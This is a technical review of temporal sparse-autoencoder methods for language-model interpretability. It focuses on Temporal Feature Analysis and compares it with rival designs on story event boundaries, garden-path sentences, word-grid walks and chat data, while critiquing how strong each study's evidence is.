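T-SAE assumes that a high-level feature stays active from one token to the next. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) disputes this, since features for concepts often activate at scattered positions across a text. It proposes training the SAE on the average activation over a whole span, so that each feature describes the span and need not be smooth within it. However, averaging discards the order within the span, which a study of how a sentence unfolds would need.

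Temporal crosscoders instead use one sparse code for activations from several positions in a sequence. They adapt the crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that originally used one sparse code for activations from different layers. *Crosscoding Through Time* presents this approach and introduces TempBench, a set of synthetic and real-world tasks for testing how well a method captures temporal structure.

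Temporal crosscoders outperformed both conventional and temporal designs in the two synthetic settings and in two of the four real-world ones. No other design came first in as many settings, but the crosscoders are not the best choice for every kind of temporal structure. Their clearest gain was on backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and returns to an earlier point. They detected it at a 40% higher rate than conventional SAEs and were 15% more effective at inducing it.

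### Features with a memory

T-SAE fixes in advance which features should be slow. Luo and colleagues let training decide. In their Persistent SAE, a BatchTopK encoder produces a sparse activation a_j,t for each feature j, and this updates a running state:

h_j,t = λ_j h_j,t−1 + (1 − λ_j) a_j,t

The decoder reconstructs x_t from the states. Each feature learns its own λ_j between 0 and 0.999. With λ_j = 0.9, a single activation of 10 raises the state to 1. The state then decays to 0.9, 0.81 and so on, halving about every seven tokens. With λ_j = 0, the feature has no memory and behaves as in a standard SAE.

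Most features had short memories after training. In Pythia-160M the median λ_j was about 0.13, so less than 2% of a state remains after two tokens. The median was higher in larger models, reaching 0.34 in Pythia-12B. Training for reconstruction alone therefore produces long memory in only a minority of features, which suggests that the assumption of independence does little harm for most of a standard SAE's dictionary.

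The few slow features carry information about context. Luo and colleagues joined passages on different MMLU subjects and trained a simple classifier to predict the subject at each token from that token's features. They measured its performance by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Gemma, the classifier scored 0.80 with the slowest 1% of features and 0.56 with a random 1%.

A running average of ordinary BatchTopK codes, with λ = 0.9 for every feature, did surprisingly well in the same test. This simpler baseline raised the AUC with the whole dictionary from 0.79 to 0.91, above the Persistent SAE's 0.83. The averaged codes reconstruct activations very poorly, so they cannot replace an SAE, but their AUC shows that standard codes contain information about the subject of a passage, spread thinly over many tokens. Lubana and colleagues compare TFA with unaveraged standard codes, so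 it is hard to tell how much of TFA's advantage on slow content a running average would provide.

### TFA against its rivals

Luo and colleagues also retrained TFA. They trained every design with 16,384 dictionary vectors, a budget of 20 active vectors per token and about half a billion tokens. The table shows the share of variance explained by the complete code and by only its 20 largest contributions. It also gives a score for how well a language model's descriptions of features predict when those features activate. Each cell gives the result for Pythia-160M first and Gemma-2-2B second.

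| Design | Variance explained | From 20 largest | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.94 / 0.73 | 0.93 / 0.72 | 0.91 / 0.87 |
| T-SAE | 0.93 / 0.70 | 0.92 / 0.68 | 0.87 / 0.85 |
| Persistent SAE | 0.93 / 0.73 | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.86 / 0.85 |
| TFA | 0.91 / 0.62 | 0.24 / 0.29 | 0.74 / 0.78 (novel code) |

TFA came last on every measure, despite being far larger. Its attention layer works on codes with 16,384 entries and adds about 1.07 billion parameters, while the Persistent SAE adds one number per feature. On one sequence of four sentences on different subjects, the Persistent SAE's slow states also separated the subjects more clearly than TFA's predictable code did.

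The column for the 20 largest contributions measures the density problem directly. TFA's complete code had about 3,700 nonzero weights per token on Gemma, and no small subset of them nearly reconstructs the activation. The Persistent SAE also reads from a fairly dense state, with about 560 nonzero entries, but most of those are small leftover values that it doesn't need. The test is harsh on TFA because keeping only the largest entries of a low-rank code destroys the pattern that makes it low-rank. The result shows that a person cannot read the predictable part feature by feature, though the part may still be useful as a whole.

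The gap in reconstruction on Gemma, 0.62 against 0.73, contradicts the near-equality that Lubana and colleagues reported. Luo and colleagues trained TFA differently, with half as many tokens, a lower learning rate and TopK for the novel code, while the other designs had the more flexible BatchTopK. TFA has a billion extra parameters and may need longer training, and a run in which the novel part dominated could also score badly. Luo and colleagues were also comparing TFA with their own method. The result shows that TFA can fall well behind standard SAEs with limited training, but not how the designs compare when each is carefully tuned.

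## Tests on stories, garden-path sentences and other structured text

To examine whether TFA captures the lasting content of a text, which reconstruction scores don't show, Lubana and colleagues chose texts whose structure they already knew, such as stories with distinct events, and checked which tokens received similar codes. These tests only describe the codes, except for one on word grids that changes the language model's activations to see whether its predictions change too.

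TFA's averaging over earlier tokens could alone account for many of the results, because averaging smooths any sequence. Priors in Time doesn't test a plain moving average. Its closest test is the version of TFA without a novel part, which also produced event blocks.

### The path of a story

Each token's code is a point in a high-dimensional space, so the codes for a story form a path from its first token to its last. Lubana and colleagues drew these paths for stories of up to 100 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of short tales in simple language. They used UMAP, which maps high-dimensional points to two or three dimensions and is designed to keep close neighbours together.

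*Priors in Time* then measures how winding the paths are, using tortuosity, a measure from the study of blood vessels in brain scans. One simple version divides the length of a path by the straight-line distance between its ends, so a straight path scores 1. If a point moves along a line through the positions 0, 4, 1, 5, 2 and 6, it travels 18 units and ends 6 units from where it began, so its tortuosity is 3. Averaging each position with the next gives 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4, a path with a tortuosity of 1.

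Lubana and colleagues also used a second measure that does not depend on the drawings. They used a Fourier transform to split a story's activations into a slow part and a fast part, each with about half of the energy. The split falls at a cycle of roughly 20 tokens. They computed the similarity between every pair of tokens in each part and compared the results with the similarities between the tokens' codes. They scored each comparison with CKA, which is 1 if the two patterns of similarity match and 0 if they are unrelated.

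The table shows tortuosity for one story, about a baby who finds a case of jewels in a shop, together with the CKA scores.

| Code | Tortuosity | Similarity to slow part | Similarity to fast part |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 108.6 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK | 86.9 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK | 1,069 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| TFA, novel | 98.2 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| TFA, predictable | 2.8 | 0.75 | 0.18 |

The BatchTopK tortuosity may be a misprint for 106.9. Either way, the predictable part follows a far smoother path than any other code.

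The word "and", for example, occurs seven times in the story. Standard SAEs tend to put all seven close together because they are the same word, while the predictable part spreads them out along the story. Lubana and colleagues also ran hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar tokens or groups. The predictable codes gave groups of consecutive tokens that roughly matched the events, while the standard codes gave groups of related words from all over the text. They found the same contrast in other stories and in a sample of computer code.

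Priors in Time compares the smooth path of TFA's predictable part to "temporal straightening", an effect neuroscientists have observed in brain recordings of people following stories and videos. A straighter path makes it easier to predict what comes next. The raw activations of the jewel story have a tortuosity of 76.9, not much below TopK's 86.9, so the model's activations as a whole do not follow a straight path. TFA's averaging could have produced the straightness of the predictable part. UMAP also distorts distances, so the exact tortuosity values mean little.

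The CKA scores are better evidence that TFA separates slow content from fast content. But averaging over earlier tokens removes fast changes almost by definition, so a moving average might also score well on the slow part. The standard SAEs' scores are weaker evidence against them than they seem, because a code that describes the whole activation should resemble both parts. Their codes do, though they resemble the fast part more. A CKA score for the raw activations would show whether the SAEs introduce this difference or whether it is already present in the activations.

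### Event boundaries and noise

For a larger test, Lubana and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 write 50 stories, most under 150 tokens, in which events change suddenly. In one, a girl wishes she could count the stars, her friend opens a laptop and starts typing, and the story turns into Python code. GPT-5 also marked where each event began and ended, and the researchers checked that these labels matched their own reading of the stories.

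Priors in Time subtracted the average code from each token's code, to remove what all tokens had in common, and then measured the cosine similarity between the codes for pairs of tokens. If the codes reflect events, similarity should be high for two tokens in the same event and low for two tokens in different events.

| Code | Within an event | Across events |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 0.3 | about 0.2 |
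| TopK | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| BatchTopK | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| TFA, novel | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| TFA, predictable | 0.56 | −0.04 |

The text of the ICLR version contains drafts of this table with inconsistent column labels and slightly different ReLU values. The 0.56 must belong to the predictable part, because the paper reports that this part's codes are much more similar within events than the other codes are.

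The gap for the predictable part is large, but the distance between tokens could explain much of it. Tokens from the same event are usually closer together than tokens from different events. In a 120-token story with four equal events, two tokens from the same event are about 10 tokens apart on average, and two from different events about 50. Any code that drifts slowly would therefore pass the test, even if it did not represent events. Lubana and colleagues do not mention matching the pairs for distance. A stricter test would take pairs exactly 10 tokens apart and compare those that cross an event boundary with those that don't.

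The similarity maps in Priors in Time offer some evidence against pure drift. They show how similar each token is to every other, and the maps for the predictable part contain distinct blocks that line up with events. A moving average with fixed weights would blur each boundary over several tokens. TFA learns its weights, and its attention maps also show blocks related to parts of events, so it may be averaging mostly over the current event. Measuring how sharply similarity falls at a boundary, for TFA and for a moving average, would show whether the predictable part follows events or only drifts. Using ordinary stories would also help, because a switch from prose to Python is unusually easy to detect.

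Lubana and colleagues next added random noise to the activations before encoding them. As the noise grew, the predictable part's maps still showed blocks, but small ones merged into larger ones. The maps of the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs faded until each token resembled only itself. Explained variance fell to about zero for standard SAEs and more slowly for TFA. The researchers take the merging as a sign that the predictable part reflects a story's structure at several scales.

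The tests added noise of up to σ = 0.04. Training scaled the activations to a length of about 1, and Gemma's have 2,304 entries. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each entry on that scale, the strongest noise was almost twice as long as the activation itself (0.04 × √2,304 ≈ 1.92). Averaging gives TFA an advantage here too, because the noise on different tokens is independent and an average over 25 tokens reduces it to a fifth. The test shows that the predictable part is robust to noise, which is useful, but an average of almost anything would also be robust.

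### Garden-path sentences

"The old man the boat" is a garden-path sentence, one that leads the reader towards a wrong interpretation. Most readers first take "the old man" to be a person and then find no verb. In the correct reading, "the old" is the subject and "man" is a verb meaning "to crew".

Lubana and colleagues first clustered the codes for a few garden-path sentences. Clusters of the predictable part grouped "man" with "the boat", as in the correct reading, while the standard SAEs' clusters fit the misleading one. For a larger test, GPT-5 wrote 50 garden-path sentences and a less ambiguous control version of each, such as "The sailors man the boat". The researchers averaged the codes over the tokens in each subject, verb and object phrase and compared the averages by cosine similarity.

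| Code | Verb–subject, garden path | Verb–subject, control | Verb–object, garden path | Verb–object, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| TopK | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| BatchTopK | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| TFA, novel | −0.06 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| TFA, predictable | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The order of the two conditions is inferred from the layout of the published figure, but swapping them would not change the size of any difference.

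Lubana and colleagues reason that a reader cannot tell which interpretation is correct until the object appears, so the model has to keep every valid interpretation in the same representation. They therefore expect verb–subject similarity to be about the same in garden-path and control sentences, and the verb to be much closer to the object than to the subject. The predictable part shows both patterns. The other codes vary much more between conditions, especially in verb–subject similarity, and the researchers consider this a weakness.

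The expectation about the object doesn't separate the methods, because every code puts the verb closer to the object in both conditions. If that closeness indicates the correct reading, BatchTopK shows it more clearly than TFA on garden-path sentences (0.77 against 0.05, compared with 0.85 against 0.47 for TFA). This fits poorly with the clusters from individual sentences, which for standard SAEs seemed to match the wrong reading.

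The argument for stability is also weak. The need to keep several interpretations applies mainly to the garden-path sentences, because the controls were designed to avoid the ambiguity, so a code that represented the ambiguity might well differ between the two. A code could also be perfectly stable while containing no information about grammar.

A plain average of all earlier activations would be such a code. For simplicity, this example assumes that the activations are equally long and at right angles to one another. In "The old man the boat", the average covers one earlier activation at "old", two at "man" and three at the second "the". The cosine similarity is √(1/2), or about 0.71, between "old" and "man", and √(2/3), or about 0.82, between "man" and "the". "The sailors man the boat" gives the same values. So the average is stable across conditions and places the verb closer to the object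 than to the subject, as Lubana and colleagues expect, although it is calculated without regard to which word is the verb.

The test is also limited because Gemma processes text from left to right. Its activation at "man" doesn't depend on "the boat", so it would be identical in the sentence "The old man walked home". The SAE code for that activation therefore cannot show that the model has revised its interpretation, only that the verb reading was already available. Later activations could contain the revised interpretation, but measuring their similarity to "man" is an indirect way to look for it. Masked language models avoid this limit because they use the words on both sides. *Garden Path Recovery in Causal and Masked Language Models* (Baitalik and Datta, 2026) compares the two kinds of model on 100 garden-path sentences with controls, but doesn't examine SAEs.

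The controls also raise problems. Some replace a word, such as "old" with "sailors", and a code that responds strongly to individual words should change when the words do. Others add a comma, which turns "The old train the young fight" into "The old train, the young fight" and makes "the young" the subject of "fight" rather than the object of "train". The verb–object comparison then measures a different grammatical relation in each condition.

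An earlier study, *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), took a more direct approach with ordinary SAEs. Michael Hanna and Aaron Mueller, who also co-wrote *Priors in Time*, studied sentences that begin like "After the woman moved the mail". The mail is what she moved if a comma comes next, but it is the subject of a new clause if the next word is "was". They scored each SAE feature by its causal effect on the probabilities of the two continuations. They then interpreted the highest-scoring features by hand and strengthened or weakened them to check what the features did. Their examples include detectors for subject nouns and object nouns.

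This is a serious counterexample to the idea that standard SAEs miss the grammar of garden-path sentences. A few features that affect the model's predictions can carry the grammatical information, even if the similarity between whole codes doesn't show it. Applying the same procedure to TFA would show whether its predictable part also affects how the model continues such sentences.

### Random walks on a word grid

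In stories and ordinary sentences, a model can rely on what it learned in training. It can do so much less in the grid test, because the grid's structure exists only in the prompt. Following a 2025 design by Park and colleagues, Lubana and colleagues placed nine random words, such as "apple", "car" and "house", on a 3×3 grid. They took a random walk of 500 tokens from neighbour to neighbour and gave the model the resulting sequence of words. After enough of the walk, the model tends to predict neighbours of the current word on the grid. A PCA plot of its activations also shows the grid.

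The same plot of the predictable codes shows the grid clearly, while the novel codes and standard SAEs only partly preserve it. Averaging could contribute to this, because neighbouring words on the grid occur close together in the walk, so averages taken at those words cover many of the same earlier words. The plot alone doesn't show that the model uses the structure TFA extracts.

Lubana and colleagues therefore took the last token of a walk and replaced the part of its representation that encodes the current position on the grid with the corresponding part for another word, the target. If the model uses this representation, it should now predict the target's neighbours. When they swapped the predictable part, the predictions shifted as expected for 4 of the 9 words. The same intervention with standard SAEs essentially never worked.

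This is the main causal evidence for TFA, and it is stronger than a similarity map because a code that only looked right would not change the predictions in the right way. But the edit failed for most of the words, and nothing explains why those five differ from the others. The main text states that no other code allowed such edits, but the appendix reports that 2 of the 4 words also responded to edits of the novel part, so only two responded to the predictable part alone. Lubana and colleagues call for larger causal tests to move from "qualitative alignment to mechanistic claims". The ICLR version leaves out the grid test, so the published conference paper has no causal evidence of this kind.

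### Conversations

The last type of structured text was chat, for which Lubana and colleagues took the first 350 tokens of each of 1,000 conversations from the UltraChat dataset. They used activations from Gemma-2-2B-IT, a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions, but kept the SAEs and the TFA they had trained on the original model. The test therefore also measured how well each method transfers to a related model.

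In a two-dimensional UMAP plot, the predictable codes separated the user's tokens from the assistant's and changed smoothly from early tokens to late ones. The other codes formed diffuse clouds. For a single conversation, the predictable part had a tortuosity of 2.0, compared with 24.8 for the raw activations and between 26.5 and 32.2 for the standard SAEs and the novel part.

TFA seems to transfer well, but the separation of speakers is hard to interpret. Most of the conversations contained only one turn from each speaker within the first 350 tokens, so the user's tokens came before the assistant's. A code that only tracked position would therefore separate the speakers fairly well. Because prompts differ in length, a better test could compare user and assistant tokens at the same position in different conversations. Conversations with many short turns would also help, since position would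 predict the speaker poorly.

### Readable features and the Llama replication

If TFA moves context into the predictable part, the novel part should still contain features that people can name. Lubana and colleagues checked this with the usual procedure for SAEs, collecting the passages that activate each feature most and computing which words the feature makes more or less likely. They show examples for optimism, manipulation, university and slang next to similar features from Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Gemma. The examples look equally readable, but four chosen examples cannot establish how readable the novel part is overall. Its description scores were lower than BatchTopK's in Luo and colleagues' comparison.

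Readers can browse the novel features on Neuronpedia and try the predictable part on their own text. According to Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, the demonstration displays a similarity matrix and supports steering, which changes activations to influence what the model writes. Readers can therefore look for event blocks in stories the researchers did not choose.

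Lubana and colleagues also repeated some of the tests on Llama-3.1-8B. They again found smooth paths through stories, blocks that matched events, robustness to noise and a visible grid. But the SAEs for Llama had not finished training, and the researchers present these results only as an indication of whether the trends carry over. The replication makes it less likely that the predictable part's behaviour is peculiar to Gemma. It is weak evidence of how far TFA outperforms standard SAEs on Llama, because an SAE that has not finished training is a weak baseline. In the ICLR version, the chat test, the feature examples and the Llama results appear only in the appendix.
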